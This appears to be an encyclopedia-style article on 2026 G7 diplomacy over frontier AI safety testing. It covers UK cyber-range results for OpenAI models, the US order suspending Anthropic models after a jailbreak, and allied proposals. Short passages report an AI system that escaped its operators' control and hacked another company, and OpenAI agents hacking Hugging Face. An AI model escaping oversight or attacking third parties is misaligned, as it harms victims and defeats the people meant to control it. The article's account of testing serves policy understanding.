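# The US refusal of France's G7 group on frontier AI safety testing (2026)

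## The G7 and government testing of frontier AI models

On 4 November 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, told the French Senate that the United States would not join a common G7 statement on the safety of the most advanced AI models. France held the G7 presidency that year and had proposed a group of senior officials from the member governments to work on the subject. A White House official called the plan unnecessary bureaucracy.

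### How the G7 decides

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part but never holds the presidency. The G7 has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. The presidency rotates each calendar year, and the country that holds it sets the priorities, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The United States takes over on 1 January 2027.

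The G7 has no staff of its own, so it relies on staff from other organisations. In 2024 the Italian presidency wanted a way to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The G7's digital working group asked the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, to design a monitoring method, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

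Between summits, G7 officials work in separate tracks, such as digital, finance and foreign affairs, each with its own ministers. AI security doesn't fall within any single track. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, lists four G7 bodies that already handle part of it. The first is the digital and technology working group. The second brings together national cybersecurity agencies. The third, which is part of the finance track under France's presidency, brings together cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. The fourth is the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign affairs track. France wanted its high-level group to make coordination across the tracks easier.

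The G7's members decide by consensus, so six governments can't outvote the seventh. This matters most for written texts, which are usually all that a G7 meeting produces. A joint declaration is issued in the name of all the members, and all of them have to agree to it. Officials negotiate the draft beforehand, and each government strikes or softens whatever it can't accept.

If one government rejects a point outright, the presidency can weaken the wording until the objector agrees, drop the point, or persuade the objector to accept the rest of the text with the disagreement on record. At the Taormina summit in 2017, for example, the leaders' communiqué noted that the United States could not join the consensus on climate change, while the other members reaffirmed their support for the Paris Agreement. This third option needs the objector's cooperation, because the document is still issued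 in the objector's name too. If a government won't accept any common text, the presidency is left with a chair's statement, which it issues in its own name and which the other members have not adopted. Such a statement can describe what ministers discussed and which options came up, but it can't commit any other government.

The G7's digital ministers issued a ministerial declaration at their Paris meeting on 29 May 2026, but their online meeting on 20 October, where AI security was one of two subjects, produced only a chair's statement on that subject, as 春夏冬 reported.

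### What governments test for

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Because these models are general-purpose, nobody designs one specifically to break into computers or to explain how a pathogen spreads, and a developer may not know how good a new model is at either until someone tests it. Governments care most about the few abilities that could cause large-scale damage.

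The evidence is most developed for cyberattacks. A model that can break into a computer network by itself lets people without a skilled team do the work of one. The UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded to the test result described below with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

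Chemical and biological weapons raise a similar worry, that a model could supply the expertise a would-be attacker lacks. The October chair's statement also covers radiological material.

Loss of control is a different problem because it needs no malicious user. It occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't readily stop it. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI system trained to probe for digital vulnerabilities escaped its operators' control and hacked another company on its own.

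Testers assess this last risk by measuring the abilities a runaway system would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models on simplified versions of two of them: copying themselves onto other computers, and doing AI research that would speed up AI development. These tests measure only ability, so they can't settle whether a model that can copy itself would try to.

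### The steps of a test

The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it measures the refusals along with the model's underlying ability. To measure the ability itself, testers need a copy with the safeguards off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their strongest models on their own servers, so only they can provide such copies. Pre-deployment testing, which examines a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release, gives the developer time to strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. Testing after release can still inform defenders, but it can't prevent people from using the model in the meantime.

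The testers then choose the tasks. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time and computing power to start with the decision the test should inform and ask which results would change it. They can then run a quick test and go deeper only where it finds a signal. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this advice and that of several sister institutes. Singapore's institute adds that testing a model alone may not measure what matters, because in practice people use it as part of a system that includes tools and other software.

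The quick tests in cybersecurity are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model exploits a flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles set by the AI Security Institute. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack chains dozens of steps together, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks of machines and services that a model has to work through from start to finish.

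Testers repeat each task because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. They also try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by adjusting its instructions, tools, time limit and the amount of text it may produce. They keep logs, partly so they can tell whether the model failed or its tools broke.

A model's success on a cyber range is easy to judge because the model has clearly reached its goal. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded with better elicitation. Two institutes may also get different scores for the same model if they give it different amounts of computing power or score partial success differently. In biology, testers can't let a model help build a weapon to see if it can, so they must use safer tasks as proxies. Even a clear score doesn't show that a model is dangerous unless there is a threshold to compare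 it with.

The last step is the report. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold sensitive material such as weapons-related test questions, cyber datasets or ways to get round a model's safeguards. Publishing this material could help an attacker, and it could spoil the test because later models might train on the questions.

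### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute is a clear example of government testing in practice. The British government set it up in 2023, and in about two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed.

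The network imitates the office IT of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one, so any way in would be unintended.

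| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The medians in the table are a better guide to the models' normal performance than that figure, which made the headlines.

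GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs show that its success was no fluke, but not that it never fails. A model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in twenty. The contrast with April is probably more informative than the perfect score. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier 32-step range that the AI Security Institute thought would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The two results don't establish a trend, because the models come from different companies and the institute can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. Still, the institute had expected the new range to remain a challenge for a good while, and models solved it the first time it was used.

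Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes some important ways in which the test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The network had automated security controls but no security team monitoring it and responding, so the test did not show whether a model could avoid detection. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began like an intruder who already has a foothold. In the next version, the institute plans to test separately from a starting point outside the network and one inside it.

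It is harder to judge whether other conditions made the test easier or more difficult. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to explore. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be capable of more than the test demanded. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but it might also have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

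The institute judged that its results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the top level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy bears on the second criterion. It fits the novelty requirement well because there was no planted route, but the setup error weakens the "end to end" part because it let the models skip some of the work of getting in. The result is therefore good evidence for the rating, but not quite a clean demonstration. The government institute that ran the test was also relying on a definition of "Critical" written by OpenAI, the company it was testing.

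Pre-deployment testing can have a tight schedule. The institute had the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Half the runs took 15 hours or more, so the institute must have run several at once to fit twelve into four days. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. It told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want fuller cyber abilities, according to Thesis9. The institute's findings became public two weeks after the documentation.

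At the median price, twelve runs cost around $2,000 in model usage, which is trivial for a government. The five months of building, the specialists who did it and the access to an unreleased model are harder to obtain, and a country that lacks them can't get the same answer by spending another $2,000. This is the practical case for governments to share tests and results, whether or not a new G7 body is the right way to do it.

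### What cooperation already existed

The G7 had been working on AI risk for three years before France made its proposal. In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks under Japan's presidency. The talks produced a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Among other things, the code includes testing for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the code's drafters built heavily on promises leading AI companies had already made to the White House under Biden.

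Without follow-up, companies could easily sign the code and forget it, so the Italian presidency turned to the OECD, which opened its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* in February 2025. Companies answer standard questions, built around the code's 11 actions, about how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information. The OECD publishes their answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to commit to taking part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025).

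Participation has grown from a low base. In April 2025 the OECD published reports from 19 organisations, and by October 2026, under a revised version of the framework, there were 31. Seven were Japanese both times, so the growth came from outside Japan, as 春夏冬 points out. The increase may not mean much for frontier models, because the OECD (2026) designed the revised version to bring in more participants, especially small and medium-sized businesses, few of which train models near the frontier.

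The bigger limitation is that companies describe their own practices in these reports, and no government has to examine a model. The reports are useful for comparing what companies say they do, but they can't reveal that a new model breaks into a hardened network in twelve out of twelve attempts.

Governments test advanced models through public bodies called AI security institutes, which have their own network. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of the seven G7 countries are members themselves, while Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced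 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network works mainly on testing methods. In 2026 it completed its first guidance document, which covers how to define the aim of a test, make results comparable, elicit a model's full ability and keep proper records. Shared methods matter because if France and Japan test the same model and get different results, they need to know whether the difference comes from the model or from their test settings. But a shared method doesn't oblige an institute to pass on a worrying result, and it doesn't settle which ministers should hear about it or what they should do next.

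The United States has been involved from the start. It launched its own institute in November 2023 and announced the international network a year later. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as Kraus notes, gave it the added task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In October 2026 President Trump announced a separate national task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force (SIF).

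Yet the United States stayed in the network. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the members' agreement on testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. American scientists were still working with French and British colleagues on how to test models in the same year that the US government declined to join a G7 statement on the subject.

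## February 2025 to June 2026: from the Paris AI summit to the Évian summit

The US government set out its objections to international rules on AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It later agreed to G7 texts on AI that didn't commit anyone to regulate AI companies. Three days before the G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in June 2026, it barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The other governments, which had been discussing how to assess the risks of such models, now also had to consider whether they could rely on being allowed to use them.

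### The Paris AI summit

On 10 and 11 February 2025, governments, companies and researchers met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023. About sixty countries signed its closing declaration in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories included China and the European Union, according to Agenda Pública. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

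A commentary in Worldcrunch argued that the American objection extended beyond the few bracketed passages that diplomats usually leave for leaders to settle. The Trump administration disliked the words "sustainable" and "inclusive" and disagreed with the outlook behind them.

Vice President JD Vance, who led the US delegation, explained the disagreement in a speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that conferences on new technology tended to make governments too averse to risk. He objected to precautionary rules, which restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. He also said that when a dominant company calls for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

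This argument works best against detailed legal duties, which cost small firms more than large ones and are slow to revise. It works less well against testing, because a test doesn't restrict anything by itself and produces evidence about whether a restriction is needed.

Vance also warned against working with authoritarian governments. At the summit dinner, he left the room just before China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak, according to Worldcrunch.

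The British government said it stayed out because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with the harder questions of national security, though the commentary called its refusal a mystery. The Americans stayed out for nearly the opposite reason, because they thought the text leaned towards too much regulation.

Countries that supported the Paris declaration could sign it even if others refused, but in the G7 the same refusal would have prevented a joint declaration. Europe was moving some way towards the American position. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that just after the Paris summit the EU withdrew its plan for an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The EU also moved to simplify the requirements of its AI Act, which CEPA attributes partly to a wish to appease the Americans and partly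 to worries about European competitiveness.

The United States accepted some G7 texts on AI. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, under Canada's presidency, President Trump joined the other leaders in a statement called *AI for Prosperity*, which was mostly about getting businesses and governments to use AI. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which tracks members' compliance, found that Trump had agreed to every AI commitment at the 2018 and 2025 summits. It puts US compliance with those commitments at 76%, slightly above the G7 average of 74%. These scores depend on how the group grades each commitment, and a government can easily keep an undemanding one. They are still evidence that the Trump administration did not reject all G7 work on AI.

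### The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026

France set four priorities for the digital ministers during its presidency: secure AI, wider use of AI by businesses, a resilient and sustainable digital sector, and the protection of children online. Officials from the seven governments then negotiated a joint declaration for the ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May.

Two days before that meeting, French officials told reporters that the United States wouldn't commit to tackling the tech sector's environmental impact and was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*). The officials said consensus was hardest to reach on the environment. This is the French side's account of an ongoing negotiation, but the published declaration fits it well.

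France had called its third priority "resilience and sustainability", which the declaration changed to "resilience and resource efficiency". The ministers acknowledged that digital technology uses a growing amount of energy and natural resources, but that part of the declaration is mostly about securing an affordable energy supply and contains nothing on climate or emissions. The ministers only "note" France's own work, such as an overview of good practice in the sector. In diplomatic drafting, noting something does not commit the other governments to anything.

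Under the heading "Promoting Secure AI", the G7 digital ministers (2026) recognised that AI systems can have design flaws and security holes, and that malicious actors can use these systems for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They did not mention loss of control over AI. They said governments needed to understand advanced AI and should take a "pro-innovation" approach to these risks. The only scheme for companies that they endorsed was the voluntary reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process.

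The ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI in this part of the declaration, and again didn't use the words "AI safety". But the UK government's web page introducing the text, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), lists "AI safety" first among the subjects covered. The government evidently considered the two terms close enough to swap, even though it had replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute the year before.

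The ministers promised to start discussions among various stakeholders, including the OECD and members of the international network of AI security institutes, with the aim of "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". This promise is the passage that matters most for France's later proposal. A risk assessment framework is a procedure for deciding which dangers to test for, how to score the results and what score calls for action. If another company or a government uses different levels from OpenAI's, officials can't easily tell whether two models with different ratings are equally dangerous.

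The United States agreed to this passage along with everyone else. The commitment was modest. The ministers promised to hold discussions "under France's G7 presidency", which had seven months left, but didn't promise a result, a new body or any testing. They closed the declaration by welcoming the US presidency of the G7 in 2027.

By the end of May, the American limits were fairly clear. The United States would name the risks of misuse and compare methods of assessing them, but it wouldn't discuss regulating companies. A group of senior officials who exchanged information about frontier AI models wouldn't necessarily have exceeded those limits, because it wouldn't have regulated anyone.

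### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two weeks later the US government took a far more drastic step against an AI company than anything in the French drafts. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws.

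At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

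The order relied on export controls, which governments have long used for weapons and sensitive technology. These controls can apply to a foreign national in a San Francisco office because US law treats releasing controlled technology to that person as an export to their country, known as a deemed export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of these controls and advised AI developers to consider how they would check their users' nationality.

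The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. The company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no other sure way to exclude foreigners.

The government cited national security, but the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The company later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government issued its directive after learning of their report.

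Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic argued that if recalling models over such narrow flaws became the general standard, it would halt almost all new releases by frontier developers. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

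This account comes from Anthropic, which was losing business because of the order, and the government never published a technical case to compare it with. However, Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's own testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which supports its account. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the letter.

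The jailbreak also doesn't explain the whole order. It might justify withdrawing Fable 5, which Anthropic considered fit for the public because of its safeguards. But Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with, and Anthropic controlled its risk by choosing who could use it. On 26 June, the government restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations before anyone else, which suggests that it was at least partly concerned about foreign access itself.

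The most awkward feature of the order for the rest of the G7 was that it treated allies and adversaries alike. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. As Anthropic described the order's terms, they applied to British government testers as well as to hostile intelligence services. Allied institutes need access to a model to test it, and the US government had shown that it could withdraw that access in an afternoon.

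### How the allies reacted and how access returned

European governments had talked for years about a US "kill switch", the possibility that Washington might cut them off from American technology. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the order as confirming those fears. Zach Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE, told the Associated Press that countries could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models.

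On his way to the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode highlighted a need to "build out and diversify", and in a speech in Dublin he argued that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada had already announced a plan that month to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI suppliers. The European Commission had also presented its tech sovereignty package before the order, so the order strengthened a policy that was already under way.

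President Macron's reaction was more mixed. He called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised frontier AI models could be dangerous, but criticised the order as a "strictly nationalist" response, according to Newsday (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. This was probably a better argument to put to the Trump administration than an appeal to solidarity, because the administration wanted the world to use American AI. Macron said France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

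Access to Mythos 5 partly resumed on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence to export either model, expressly including deemed exports, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

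In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models before release, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

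These promises were made only to the US government. The dispute ended with the company and the US government working more closely on pre-deployment testing, but the allies that had lost access gained no say in how any similar dispute would be handled.

Anthropic also concluded from the affair that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act. This bore directly on the G7's discussions. Anthropic began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon technique would score very low for added ability. A government using such a scale might still have acted,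 but it would have had to say which score prompted its decision.

### What the leaders agreed at Évian

The leaders met at Évian, in the French Alps, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. *G7 France* (2026), a volume published for the summit, had forecast a focus on improving AI safety and establishing strong international governance for AI. The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none was specifically about AI. Their only agreement on frontier models was one paragraph in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

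In the paragraph, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They were to do this with financial supervisors, financial institutions and tech companies. The leaders also asked the G7's cyber expert group, part of the finance track, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more within existing G7 groups.

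The emphasis on finance makes some sense, since banks run on old, interconnected software that a model like Mythos could help someone attack. But the paragraph doesn't mention testing models before release, common standards for tests or access to American models. It also gives no task to the digital ministers, who had promised three weeks earlier to start comparing risk assessment frameworks. The phrase "existing G7 groups" is hard to reconcile with any plan for a new one.

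Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the leaders at the summit as agreeing unanimously to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Those words don't appear in the growth statement, and its paragraph on frontier models contains nothing equivalent.

### What the leaders only discussed

The order against Anthropic had given the allies an urgent request of their own, for wider access to advanced models. Representatives of several countries raised it with American officials, mainly Lutnick, at the opening dinner on Monday 15 June. The trusted partners scheme came out of these talks. It would let selected foreign countries or companies use advanced US models despite the restrictions. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, relied on three diplomatic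 sources for this, one of whom said the talks were still going on.

The purpose was mainly defensive. Before the order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of hospitals, power grids and water supplies, use Mythos to scan their own systems for vulnerabilities. A country that loses such a tool has to defend its networks with weaker ones. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, pointed out that the two sides' financial systems are interconnected, and said it was in their "mutual interest" that European citizens and companies could safely use the best models (The National, 2026). Her point has some force, since an attack on a European bank could easily cause losses at an American one.

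Nobody published terms for the scheme. It was unclear who would decide which partners to trust, what those partners would have to do in return, and whether the US could drop them again without notice. The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication" with its allies and was still addressing its security concerns with Anthropic's model. On the last day of the summit, Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). When the controls ended two weeks later, foreign users regained access to Fable 5 without any scheme, which removed the immediate pressure to agree on one.

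The executives of the main AI companies made their own proposals at a working lunch on 17 June. The lunch was closed to the press, so most of what is known about it comes from the companies or unnamed participants.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial expert analysis of what models can do and the risks they pose, and give governments a place to cooperate. Of the ideas raised at the lunch, his was the closest to the high-level group that France proposed in the autumn.

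Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter". The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that two people with knowledge of the discussions told CNBC that he and Hassabis wanted a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei's proposal was the broadest and included structured access to frontier AI models, a trade in chips and components that excluded China, and cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He made it five days after the US government had forced Anthropic's best models offline.

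The case for a US-led coalition is that most frontier models come from American companies, and only the US government can compel those companies to do anything. A standard that Washington doesn't support would have little effect on them. A US-led body might also be the only kind that this administration would join. The drawback for the allies is that the United States would be in charge, and its decisions had just given them reason to worry.

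Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that there had been "a coalescing" around a US-led forum of democratic countries, and that common standards would be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", as reported in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Countries would keep their access in return for following the standards, which joined two questions that the diplomats had been treating separately. Altman made the bargain explicit two weeks later in the *Financial Times*, proposing a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

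It is hard to tell how much the governments supported this. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney had likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board coordinates financial rules among countries but has no legal power to impose them. CNBC's sources said Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, and his office didn't immediately comment. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, summarized the lunch more cautiously: "I think the consensus was we need something." Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said that AI was "both great and could be bad", but didn't commit to any of the proposals.

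Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the executives' offer self-serving, because a single set of standards would spare the companies the cost of following different rules in each country. It still recommended that the G7 accept the offer, provided that civil society took part and the standards were enforceable. The best precedent it cites is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, also under a French presidency, to fight money laundering. The task force can't fine anyone, but countries on its blacklist have trouble doing business with foreign banks. Losing access to frontier models could be a similar penalty. But the G7's members wanted the task force's rules to apply mostly to others, whereas AI standards would affect American companies first, so the US government has less reason to want them enforced.

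Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, also attended the lunch. Politico has reported that he worries whoever owns the standards will gain a lasting advantage. There are good reasons to take this seriously. If the largest American developers help write the tests, those tests will tend to suit the safeguards and staff they already have, and a smaller company will have to spend heavily to catch up. If access also depends on following the standards, other countries will find it hard to leave and write their own. Vance had made a similar point in Paris about dominant companies that ask for safety rules.

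Mensch has a commercial interest too, since Mistral sells itself as a European alternative. In May he had told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe had two years to avoid spending the next decade as a customer of American and Chinese suppliers, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. His worry is a stronger reason for European governments to help write common standards than to have none, because without them the American companies and their government would keep deciding by themselves which models are safe to release.

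Macron tried to turn the talks into a commitment before the leaders left. At his closing press conference he described a "platform" on which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security risks. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon", he said (Macron 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*), adding that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. None of the other leaders had signed a text about such a platform. Macron may well have heard general assent at the leaders' lunch, but Lehane had heard support there for a forum led by the United States.

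## September 2026: calls for oversight and the first ministers' meeting

In June, Macron had promised that ministers would meet in September to finalise common standards for frontier AI models. By then the public had become much more worried about AI, and Canada was proposing an international body to assess models before their release. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. On the same day, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

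### Why the subject became urgent

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies on X of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building the technology sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, Dario Amodei said that AI development should slow down and that companies would have to coordinate to do so. Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right", as reported in The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

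Coxon's account of what colleagues believed isn't direct evidence of what AI can do, but OpenAI had disclosed a real incident that summer. Its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. Concern had grown since then, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026).

Amodei's call for a slowdown raised a legal problem, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. He therefore asked the US government to loosen those restrictions for work on AI safety. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the request a red flag, saying a few Silicon Valley companies shouldn't set the standard and then "pull up the ladder behind them". He also objected to people putting a percentage on the risk of human extinction, because such figures look like measurements but express a gut feeling. Gomez competes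 with the companies he was criticising, but he was right about the numbers. His objection is also a reason to test models, since testers can at least measure what a model can do.

Roland Lescure, France's finance minister, was also suspicious, saying on 16 September that the calls for a slowdown served the interests of American AI companies. His suspicion was compatible with the French government's effort to form a G7 group on the subject, because a government that distrusts the companies' motives has even more reason to want its own evidence.

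Trump dismissed the warnings in an online post, calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and treating the idea that AI would destroy the world as another hoax. In a speech in France on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would work with "like-minded partners like Canada, the United Kingdom and others" on evaluating models, verification and early warning. She also planned to invite the main AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow down.

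Canada's government took a position in between. Solomon said the same day that the growing appetite for AI regulation was a "good thing", but when asked whether AI threatened humanity's existence, he said only that "we take all the risks seriously". He pointed to the $50 million that Canada's new AI strategy gave its AI Safety Institute, which tests existing models. He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to develop AI that is safe by design.

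### The body that Carney wanted to copy

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, attended von der Leyen's speech. Earlier that week he had told Bloomberg that countries needed to coordinate on AI and that "ultimately" a technology stability board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board" would make sense.

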